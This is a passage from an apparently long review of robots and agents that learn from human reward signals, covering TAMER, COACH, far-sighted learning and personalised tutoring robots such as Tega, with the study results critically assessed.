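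However, Knox also moved the object, and the behaviours gave him reasons to move it differently. Magnetic control, for instance, is impossible to teach without putting the object behind the robot. This probably matters less with a discount factor of 0. An agent that counts future rewards values an action partly by where it leads, which depends on what the trainer does with the object next, whereas TAMER's prediction depends only on the rewards for that action in similar states. Where Knox put the object therefore determined which situations the robot learned about, but not which actions were good in them. Still, if the object never went behind Nexi, the robot would have to rely on samples collected elsewhere to choose its actions there.

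Knox and colleagues could have removed this difference by moving the object through the same sequence of positions in every session. Alternatively, they could have asked several people to judge one recording of the robot's movements and fitted a separate model to each person's rewards, as in the example with reversed labels.

The researchers also report only one successful session for each behaviour, so it is unclear how much repeated attempts at the same behaviour would have varied. Chance does not plausibly explain differences as large as approaching an object versus turning away from it, but it could explain smaller ones, such as whether a robot stops 50 or 60 centimetres away. The researchers published videos and maps of the predicted rewards, but no measurement of how closely the robot followed each intended behaviour.

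The features and actions also limited what Nexi could learn. The 2013 version could not move backwards, unlike the earlier one, so if someone pushed the object closer than two feet, the robot had no direct way to back off to a conversational distance. It also tracked an object rather than a person, so it could not learn to stand closer to one user than to another.

The experiment departed most from its aim in its choice of trainer. The MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* describes the project as a system for "ordinary, non-technical users", but the trainer was Knox, who had written his doctoral thesis on TAMER. He knew how the software assigned credit, which behaviours it could represent and what made a press useful. His results show that the same learner could acquire at least four behaviours from different rewards, which was new for a robot, but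 not that ordinary owners could have taught Nexi what they wanted.

### Which of the promised extensions followed

Knox and colleagues called further work with many trainers and other tasks "critical" to establishing how general their findings were. They were also developing far-sighted versions of TAMER, which could learn from rewards for reaching a goal. Results for these versions were published the same year, along with unexpected problems.

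Another plan was to let the trainer stop bad behaviour before it happened. In the 2012 prototype, Nexi announced its next action aloud while still carrying out the current one, and the remote had two extra buttons for judging the announcement. Ideally, the robot would learn to avoid hitting something before it had ever hit it. The researchers had promised to compare training with and without this feature, but in 2013 they still described signals of intention on Nexi as a plan.

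The experiment closest to a test of personalisation was a planned conference demonstration. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) described how visitors would train a simulated Nexi. Visitors would be "free to teach quite opposite behaviors", such as following a trainer's on-screen figure or avoiding it, so the demonstration would have combined many trainers with different goals. They wrote the description before the event, and it contains no results.

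Later tests used many trainers, but mostly had everyone teach the same thing. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, each spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers analysed data from 498 of them. Everyone had the same game and scoring rule, so differences between the agents mainly reflected how well people trained them, not what they wanted. *CREW* (2024) had 50 people each train a simulated agent on three tasks with an extended version of TAMER, and *GUIDE* (2024) recruited 50 adults for a similar comparison. *CREW* describes its experiment as the largest so far on training agents with real-time human guidance, although the museum study had about eleven times as many participants.

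Untrained people also taught a physical robot in *A User Study on Robot Skill Learning Without a Cost Function* (2018). They taught the humanoid Pepper to swing a ball on a string into a cup by rating each attempt on a five-point scale. The robot learned about as well from their ratings as from a score that cameras calculated from the distance between ball and cup. The researchers deliberately left the learning algorithm, which was not TAMER, unchanged. The study shows that non-experts can give usable feedback, at least for a task with an obvious goal. It didn't test personalisation, because all the participants had the same goal.

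TAMER proved difficult to extend to more complex tasks. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023) compared it on a real robot with SEED, a method that builds long tasks out of ready-made skills. With the same amount of human feedback, SEED learned all three tasks and TAMER never completed any of them. Nexi's behaviours needed only a few minutes of training partly because they involved just two features and four actions. An owner teaching a robot to tidy the kitchen in a particular way may run out of patience long before a method like Nexi's has enough samples.

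In the nearest successor to this work, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) taught five behaviours to a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. The robot used noisy features extracted from images instead of motion capture, and it made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer could not see those features, so the mismatch that had troubled Knox was now a permanent part of the set-up. MacGlashan and colleagues used a new algorithm, COACH, because they had found that people do not judge actions the way TAMER assumes.

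Small studies remain common. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learned from people between 2020 and 2025. It counted ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies, none of which had participants representative of the robot's intended users. The review included only studies that measured effects on both the robot and the people, so it doesn't cover the whole field.

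Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to Knox's method of pressing a button whenever he saw fit. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance. Some gave feedback whenever they liked, while others answered a prompt after every third crate. The prompted group responded more often, about nine times per person compared with five, but 93 per cent of their answers were positive, compared with 78 per cent in the unprompted group. Unprompted feedback was also a better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have made the answers more positive. No robot learned from these answers, but they suggest that a robot learning how much space a person needs should let that person decide when to comment.

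Some attempts to make TAMER more reliable would make it worse at personalisation. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm picking up a soft toy, with either a cute or a plainer face displayed on the robot. People gave 2.65 positive responses for every negative one to the cute robot and 1.71 to the plainer one, although with so few participants the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). To correct for excessive praise, they modified TAMER to compare the user's feedback with a programmed reward. If a user too often praises actions that the programmed reward marks as poor, the software starts randomly turning some of that praise into punishment. This is reasonable when the task has a right answer, but the software can't distinguish a user who is too lenient from one who disagrees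 with the programmer about how the robot should behave, so it would override both.

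## How people give reward, and why learning algorithms had to change, 2006 to 2019

Unlike Knox, most people don't know what a robot's software will do with each button press, and they give reward for their own reasons. From 2006 onwards, researchers found that a positive reward could be praise for the last action or a hint about the next one, and that silence could mean approval or disapproval. This is a problem for personalisation because if two people mean different things by the same reward, an algorithm that treats them alike will misinterpret at least one of them.

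### What trainers mean by a reward, and by silence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described both kinds of reward as feedback. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The software treated rewards about objects like any others.

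All but one of the trainers succeeded, but many used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Thomaz and her colleagues could identify some of these hints with confidence. If Sophie was facing the shelf and a trainer rewarded an empty bowl that was still on it, the reward could hardly be praise, since no correct step ended that way. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray like this. The algorithm could not represent a hint, so it credited the reward to what Sophie had already done, such as putting down the spoon just before the trainer rewarded the bowl.

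The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8 per cent on average, and most already favoured them in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to it. Unlike Cobot's users, they gave more feedback as training went on. Several said in interviews that they had come to realise the feedback was helping, so the amount of reward Sophie received depended partly on what her trainers believed about her.

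A trainer's silence is just as ambiguous. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. After each action, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified 227 training sessions from their first two studies by what the trainer did most of the time.

| | Punished most wrong actions | Let most wrong actions pass |
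|---|---|---|
| Rewarded most correct actions | 93 | 125 |
| Let most correct actions pass | 6 | 3 |

Silence therefore usually meant that the dog had made a mistake in 125 sessions and that it had done well in six, although all these trainers wanted the same behaviour. In the first study, people with more experience of training real dogs were more likely to reward without punishing, a common method among dog trainers. The researchers had recruited some participants from dog-training groups, so the table probably overstates how common this style is. In a third study, with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, trainers both rewarded and punished in 151 of the 178 sessions with the dog.

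Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. This gives:

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The researchers estimated ε at 0.085 in the first two studies. At that value, if a trainer rewards freely and rarely punishes (μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9), silence has a probability of 0.17 after a correct action and 0.83 after a wrong one. A dog that had no idea whether its action was right should then take silence as making it 83 per cent likely that the action was wrong. If the trainer has the opposite habits, silence should leave the dog 83 per cent sure that the action was right. If both values are 0.1, silence gives the dog no information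 about its action.

TAMER's designers had to choose one meaning of silence for all trainers. The 2009 version ignored silence, while the version in Knox and Stone's later grid experiments treated it as a reward of zero and learned from it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) instead built algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account. But trainers can change strategy during training. In the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with reward alone ended with both reward and punishment.

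### How generous rewards keep an agent from its goal

Generous rewards cause a different problem when the agent counts future rewards. Suppose a robot must walk along a path to a goal without entering a garden.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Path | Path | Goal |
| **Centre** | Path | Garden | Garden |
| **Bottom** | Start | Garden | Garden |

The trainer gives +1 for every correct step, including a step out of the garden onto the path, and −1 for every wrong one. The direct route is up, up, right, right, which gives a total reward of 4 and ends the session. But from the middle of the top row, one step from the goal, the robot can instead step down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1). This returns it to the same place with a net gain of 2, and it can repeat the loop. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit.

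The robot's discount factor, γ, determines whether it takes the circuit. Entering the goal from that square is worth 1. Circling forever is worth about 0.7 at γ = 0.7, so the robot finishes the task. Circling is worth 4.2 at γ = 0.9 and more than 49 at γ = 0.99, so in both cases the robot never finishes. Even a special reward of 10 for reaching the goal would not help at γ = 0.99. The robot fails to finish even though the trainer has scored every step correctly.

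Knox and Stone had good reason to expect such circuits. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game. Knox and Stone were also the first to point out that everyone who had built a system to learn from human reward had chosen a short-sighted agent. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie 0.75 and TAMER 0. One system for controlling an artificial arm used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of an immediate one.

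Knox and Stone first tested the explanation using reward models that 19 people had trained in Mountain Car. They had new agents maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the test allowed, although each collected more reward per attempt than at γ = 0. However, the trainers had taught a myopic agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

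In the next experiment, people therefore trained agents with different discount factors directly. They had to lead a simulated robot frog to water through a grid of 30 squares, along a route of at least 19 moves. The agent predicted its trainer's reward as TAMER does, then used the predictions to plan ahead, recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per move. Any failure therefore came from what the agent was maximising, not from how well it maximised it. The researchers analysed data from 42 trainers, each of whom taught an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents reached the water five times within 300 moves, and the difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). In 35 of the 42 cases (83 per cent), the learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit.

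The trainers also adapted. With a discount factor of γ = 0, all of them gave more positive than negative reward, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative than positive. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, complained that it responded only to the punishment key. The algorithm therefore influenced the reward people gave, so two users with identical wishes could send quite different signals if their robots had different discount factors.

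### Sending the agent back to the start

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the supply of reward. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task continuing, so that an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and could keep receiving reward. In the small grid above, the direct route now yields 1 per step indefinitely, and the circuit only 0.5. In general, a trainer can be more generous by adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task without changing the best policy.

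Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment in this form, with data from 107 trainers. Success no longer depended much on the discount factor as long as it was below 1, though agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did best. They had first reported this result in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, and they describe it as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

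The far-sighted agents also coped better than myopic ones with new starting points and blocked routes. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten squares off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from every square. When the usual route was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, whereas no agent with a γ below 0.9 did. This ability would help an owner who doesn't want to teach a robot a new route whenever somebody moves a chair.

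The repair worked because the agent could plan over all 30 squares, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that concentrated on squares near the agent, as many practical algorithms do. Agents using it took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the full planner. Because people mostly give positive rewards and the software initially valued every square at zero, agents came to value the squares they had visited more than the others and tended to stay among them. Knox and Stone therefore still recommended myopic learning for practical systems, although it requires the trainer to judge every step.

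### Reward as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used the same nine-square garden to test whether people would avoid positive circuits if they understood that the learner was after the reward. They showed 39 people isolated steps by different virtual dogs. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through doing nothing, to a few treats (+1). A dog that followed the path to the square before the goal, then returned to the start through two garden squares, would have earned an average of 1.20 per six-step lap. Of the 39 people, 36 gave rewards that created at least one positive circuit.

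When asked, 35 of the 39 people said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so most did not assume that dogs ignore the future. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on this experiment, identified only one person whose feedback followed the pattern that would teach a reward-maximising dog. The others seemed to use rewards to tell the dog what was right. Similarly, a child who gets a sticker for using the toilet is supposed to learn what the toilet is for, not how to get stickers.

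In a more realistic test, Ho and colleagues had people train one dog over several days. The dog's improvement was scripted, but the trainers believed they had caused it. After two perfect days, the six-step lap still earned 0.67 on average. With seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though people still rewarded the individual correct steps. Trainers may therefore remove some circuits eventually, but slowly. The researchers report the same bias towards communication in a third set of experiments, where people trained learners that actually responded to them, including some that maximised reward. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

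But trainers rewarded and punished different things, even though they all had the same instructions and wanted the same final behaviour. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 trainers rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path and punished it for being in the garden, whichever way it was going. Most of this second group had understood the task, since they had mentioned the goal, the house, when describing it beforehand. If the dog walked back along the path, away from the house, the first group tended to punish it and the second tended to reward it.

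### The same step earns praise or blame

MacGlashan and colleagues found that the same person doesn't always give the same action the same feedback, as they would if rewards labelled actions as right or wrong. In their experiment, participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant judged three walks. In the first two, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that third walk, on a scale from −50 to 50.

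| Behaviour on the first two walks | Third walk compared with before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to praise it in a dog that had been bad and to punish it in the others. Responses in the bad group differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. TAMER and the algorithms that allow for different meanings of silence assume that a trainer's reward depends only on the state and the action. In this experiment, it also depended on the agent's earlier behaviour.

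### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward, by the trainer's standard, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy for every action from s onward. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than what the agent usually does in that state.

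If crossing the green squares is worth 1, the long way round 2 and the shortest permitted route 3, then V is about 1 for a dog that almost always crosses the green squares, and taking the long way round has an advantage of +1. For a dog that almost always takes the shortest permitted route, V is about 3 and the long way round has an advantage of −1. For a dog that always takes the long way round, the advantage is 0. People's feedback in the experiment matched the first two predictions but not the third. When a dog that had always taken the long way round did so again, people punished it, perhaps because they were annoyed that it had not improved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, but weaker evidence that people give the advantage as feedback.

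COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) builds on a standard result about policies. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let θ be the weights that determine these probabilities. The expected total reward, J, rises fastest if the weights move in this direction:

∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely, and E is an average over the states and actions the agent meets. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves this average unchanged. V(s) is the same for every action, and since the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, any increases and decreases in them cancel out. The advantage can therefore replace Q. Most algorithms of this type use a learned component, the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback, f, in its place:

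θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

The learning rate α sets the size of each change. Suppose a robot is equally likely to stay or move, has one adjustable weight for each action, and uses α = 1. A single reward of +1 for staying would raise the probability of staying from 0.50 to 0.73, while a single reward of −1 instead would lower it to 0.27.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. A trainer has to judge the agent's policy from its behaviour, but people seem to be good at this. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the improving dog, participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with how reliably it chose the right steps.

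COACH offers another explanation for why Cobot's users gave less feedback over time. As an agent adopts a good action, V rises towards the value of that action and the action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer whose feedback matches the advantage gives less and less of it. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when feedback is zero, which suits a trainer who falls silent when satisfied, but COACH would learn nothing from silence meant as disapproval.

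### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to teach a TurtleBot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot could move forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. In "push–pull", it approached the ball when far away and backed away when close. In "hide", it backed away from the ball when close and turned away from it when far away. In "ball following", it went to the ball, and in "cylinder navigation", it went to the cylinder. In "alternate", it travelled back and forth between the two.

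The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that feedback can change several of them at once. An action's share of the credit halved in about half a second for +1 and −1, but in almost four minutes for +4, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions with one press of +4.

The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes with the same settings throughout. With TAMER, it learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed at the other two, which the trainer had taught by combining simpler lessons. For "alternate", the robot practised with the ball and the cylinder separately before it saw both together. For "cylinder navigation", it first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a reward of +4.

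TAMER failed at "alternate" because it forgot what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a simpler case to show why. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They first used many rapid rewards, which TAMER adds together, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for staying, it moved forward.

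TAMER treats each reward as an example of how much an action is worth. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A single press adds an example in which staying earned only 1. If this lowers the prediction for staying to 2.5, moving forward now has the higher predicted value. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely. A user whose enthusiasm fades after the first day could easily run into TAMER's problem, and would not know why a reward had made the robot worse.

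The comparison is less fair to TAMER on "cylinder navigation". MacGlashan and colleagues expected TAMER to fail this task because it cannot reward a long series of past actions. The failure is therefore better evidence about the effect of the missing +4 button than about what rewards mean. As with Nexi, the trainer was one of the paper's authors. The results are qualitative, with no count of repeated sessions or measure of how well the robot performed.

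The TurtleBot study mostly repeats the evidence Knox had produced with Nexi that one learner can acquire several behaviours. Push–pull and hide are the most useful pair, because they require opposite responses to a distant ball and the robot learned both with the same features, actions and settings. The other two behaviours depended heavily on which objects the trainer showed the robot and in what order, so much more than the reward changed.

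However, the study also suggests that engineers can't choose just any reasonable learner and rely on the user's rewards to do the rest. The same button press in the same situation could push the robot in opposite directions under TAMER and COACH. COACH fits trainers who compare the agent with its past behaviour, but hints from Sophie's trainers would still make it wrongly strengthen whatever she had just done. It would do little better with people who reward a dog for being on the path, since their rewards would strengthen steps in both directions. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH with a single trainer, who knew how it worked and deliberately gave feedback that suited it.

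*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Arumugam and colleagues taught agents tasks in the video game Minecraft directly from screen pixels, in 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. They first trained part of the network to compress game images, without any feedback, and then kept that part fixed. An agent could then learn a new task in the same setting, they wrote, "only requiring a shift in the trainer's feedback signals". But they also had to set how far back in time each piece of feedback applied. MacGlashan and colleagues had used 0.2 seconds, while Arumugam and colleagues needed just over one second, and they describe the right value as specific to both the trainer and the task. A user with slower reactions might therefore need a different setting, which can't be adjusted by changing the rewards.

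## Robots that learn a separate policy for each user, 2011 to 2026

Nexi and the TurtleBot each had one expert trainer. In two studies in Boston-area schools, a robot called Tega had a separate learner for each child, as Cobot had for each user. Tega learned from the children's facial expressions and answers instead of button presses.

### A prosthetic arm trained by key presses

Artificial limbs seem well suited to personal training. A myoelectric prosthesis turns electrical signals from the user's muscles into movement. These signals vary between people and over time, so specialists often have to recalibrate the limb. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) proposed that users could instead train the controller by approving or disapproving of the arm's movements.

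They tested this on a simulated arm, using muscle signals recorded from one able-bodied person who reached, relaxed and retracted an arm on cue. Every 5 milliseconds, the learner received the signals and the angles of the simulated wrist and elbow, and chose how fast to turn each joint. A trainer watched the arm on a screen, with its target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than 10 minutes of training, the arm stayed on target most of the time, even with signals recorded on a different day.

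In some positions the arm consistently settled a little to one side of the target. Pilarski and colleagues attribute this largely to the trainer's judgement of how well the arm was doing, so the trainer's personal taste may have slightly influenced the policy. But they had signals from only one person, so they could not compare users. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because two amputees with different muscle signals would need different policies even if they wanted the same movements and gave identical rewards.

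In *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024), a bionic-limb controller first learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning then improves it while the user plays a game.

### A robot that learned from preschoolers' faces

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that placed Tega, a robot built at the MIT Media Lab, in three preschool classrooms for two months. Tega is about the size of a teddy bear and has an animated face on a smartphone screen. Children aged 3 to 5 played a tablet game with the robot, learning Spanish words as they helped a cartoon toucan travel to Spain. The toucan taught the words, and Tega acted as a supportive classmate.

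A second smartphone beside the robot ran commercial software that analysed the child's face. It estimated valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the child's expression looked) from −100 to 100, and engagement from 0 to 100. The robot's state combined three levels of valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the past five seconds, and whether the last answer was right, giving 24 possible states.

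Each time the child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose one of seven actions. Six expressed a mood through movement and speech. It might act excited and say "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", for example, or yawn and say it was tired. The seventh was to add nothing to the game's usual response. Tega learned by SARSA, a close relative of the Q-learning used for Sophie, from this reward:

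reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The robot received 50 points when a child had a neutral expression and an engagement of 50, and 80 points when a child smiled with a valence of 60 and an engagement of 80.

For comparison, some children had a robot that kept its starting policy. That policy mostly mirrored the child's mood, but leaned towards negative moods when the child was wrong or distracted. Thirty-four children took part, and 27 completed the three sessions needed for the analysis. Gordon and colleagues then excluded nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. That left nine children with a personalised robot and nine with the unchanging one.

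Over seven sessions, the personalised policies moved steadily away from the starting policy, and by the end they differed greatly from one another. They had not settled, which is unsurprising given sessions of only a few minutes. The entries for negative valence hardly changed because the robot never saw a child look unhappy for long.

It is unclear how much of the difference between the policies came from the children. The robot chose its actions at random 75 per cent of the time in the first session, 50 per cent in the second and 25 per cent after that. With so much randomness and so little data, two copies of the learner would probably have learned different policies from the same child. Gordon and colleagues measured the distance between different children's policies, but not the distance between policies trained separately with the same child.

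They also compared the children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's non-verbal behaviours. Valence rose after a nod or an interested lean and fell sharply after a display of sadness. Engagement changed significantly only after the yawn, which lowered it. Engagement made up 60 per cent of the reward, even though the robot's gestures had little effect on it.

After seeing this, the researchers expected personalisation to affect only valence. From the first session to the last, valence rose by 7 points with the personalised robot and fell by 18 with the non-personalised robot, each with a standard error of 6. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.0251). But the rise of 7 is barely larger than its standard error, so the result depends mostly on the decline in the comparison group. That group's robot may also have seemed more repetitive,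 since it did not learn. Valence was also part of the reward, and the same software measured both. Gordon and colleagues report that children learned some of the Spanish words, but not whether those with a personalised robot learned more.

### Stories chosen for each child

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, used Tega in a larger study that tested what children had learned. The 67 children, aged 4 to 6, were all bilingual or learning English and came from 12 classrooms in three schools. The researchers divided them into three groups with similar ages and language skills. Over three months, 22 children interacted with a personalised robot, 22 interacted with a robot that followed a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot.

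In each weekly session, Tega told the child a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell it. The 20 states combined four levels of facial expressiveness with five responses to a question: no answer, or a short or longer answer, each with or without prompting. The six actions were types of sentence, classified by whether they contained a word new to the child and whether their grammar was below, at or above the child's level. Tega could choose only a whole book, which contained a mixture of these types, rather than individual sentences.

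Half of the reward was for engagement and half was for learning. If the child's expressiveness was at level *n* from 1 to 4, an answered question earned 25*n* points for engagement and an unanswered one earned 25(*n* − 5). The points for learning depended on the retelling:

- −100 if the child repeated no phrase from the story
- 0 for a phrase with familiar words and simple grammar
- 50 for a phrase with either a new word or grammar at or above the child's level
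- 100 for a phrase with both

The robot received a reward of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 when a very expressive child answered a question and later repeated a phrase with a new word and challenging grammar. It received 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × (−100) = −62.5 when an equally expressive child gave no answer and repeated nothing. The researchers included engagement in the reward so that the robot would not simply choose the hardest books.

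To measure learning, the researchers worked 25 unfamiliar words, such as "clamor" for "noise", into four of the stories. Children in both robot groups heard these stories, but the personalised robot chose among easier and harder versions. The children then matched each word to one of four pictures, so guessing would give an error rate of 75 per cent.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
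| No robot | 79% | 75% |
| Fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% |
| Personalised | 74% | 51% |

Children with the personalised robot made significantly fewer errors at the end than those with the fixed curriculum (p = 0.028). The gap was 0.69 standard deviations, or about two and a half words out of 25. Having a robot at all made a larger difference than personalising it. The fixed-curriculum group finished 1.18 standard deviations ahead of the group with no robot, and the personalised group finished 1.72 ahead.

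The evidence on grammar is much weaker. In their abstract, Park and colleagues write that the personalised group used more of the target sentence structures than the other groups, but the paper gives no scores or statistical test for this. The MIT Media Lab's *Personalized Robot Storytelling Companion* claims only that the children used more complex syntax than when they started, which children of this age might well do without a robot.

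The personalised group also leaned forward more during the stories and had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. But their skin conductance was higher even during the opening greeting, when both robots were supposed to behave alike. Good memories of earlier sessions could explain this, or a difference between the groups unrelated to the robot.

As in the earlier study, the policies had not settled by the end. The robot had about 423 training examples per child for 120 combinations of state and action, or fewer than four per combination. Park and colleagues found that pairs of children's policies favoured the same action in only 21 per cent of states on average, and they take this as strong evidence of personalisation. But two policies choosing at random among six actions would agree in about 17 per cent of states, so noise could produce almost the same result.

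The vocabulary test is better evidence than the policies themselves, because it measured something useful outside the reward signal. Of the studies described here, this one provides the best evidence that people benefit from a robot that learns a separate policy for each of them. It is less clear whether the benefit depended on learning from reward. The software also kept a list of the words each child knew and updated its estimate of the child's grammar after every retelling. A simple rule that used this information to choose a slightly harder book each week might have worked as well.

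### The same reward function for every child

Each Tega study used one reward function for every child. The reward signals differed only because the children reacted differently. Suppose an engineer programs Ines's and Omar's robots to earn one point whenever their owner smiles. If Ines smiles when her robot comes over and Omar smiles when his keeps away, the robots will learn opposite policies. But neither owner chose the goal, so Omar can't teach his robot to fetch his medicine if he never smiles when it does.

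The children probably did not know that the robot was learning from their facial expressions, and they could not choose to have it teach them more and make them laugh less. Gordon and colleagues' formula gives the robot a lower reward when a child frowns in concentration than when a child smiles without learning anything. The robots adapted their methods to each child, but adults set the goal. This is reasonable for teaching vocabulary, but less so for an assistant whose users want different things. Rewarding chatbots for engagement has also caused harm.

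The children differed in how expressive their faces were as well as in what they enjoyed. Gordon and colleagues treated any engagement score below 50 as low, so a contented child with a still face might never have counted as highly engaged. Because young children vary so much in how much their faces show, Park and colleagues divided each child's expressiveness into levels based on that child's own range in the first session. The two studies used facial expression in both the state and the reward, so two children who reacted differently also gave their robots different states.

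The comparison groups in the two Tega studies show whether personalising helps, but not whether reward is the best way to do it. Researchers can also measure a child's ability and have the robot tell stories to match, without learning from reward. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) studied 17 preschoolers with a robot that either did or did not match its stories to the child's language ability. Neither Tega study had a comparison group whose robot matched stories to ability without learning from reward.

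Ahmad, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots*, came closer to comparing reward-based learning with fixed rules. A humanoid robot, NAO, played a version of snakes and ladders with schoolchildren while teaching them words from an invented language. The robot learned which kind of feedback to give each child, using a reward based on the child's gaze, facial expressions, gestures and speech. In an earlier study with the same game, the robot had followed fixed rules, such as answering a positive event with positive feedback.

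Over four sessions, children looked at the learning robot more than children in the earlier study had looked at the rule-based one. Vocabulary retention followed broadly similar trends, although it was higher in some sessions. Ahmad and colleagues compared two separate studies instead of randomly assigning children to one robot or the other, so differences between the children or the occasions could explain the results.

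### Three reward functions in a shopping mall

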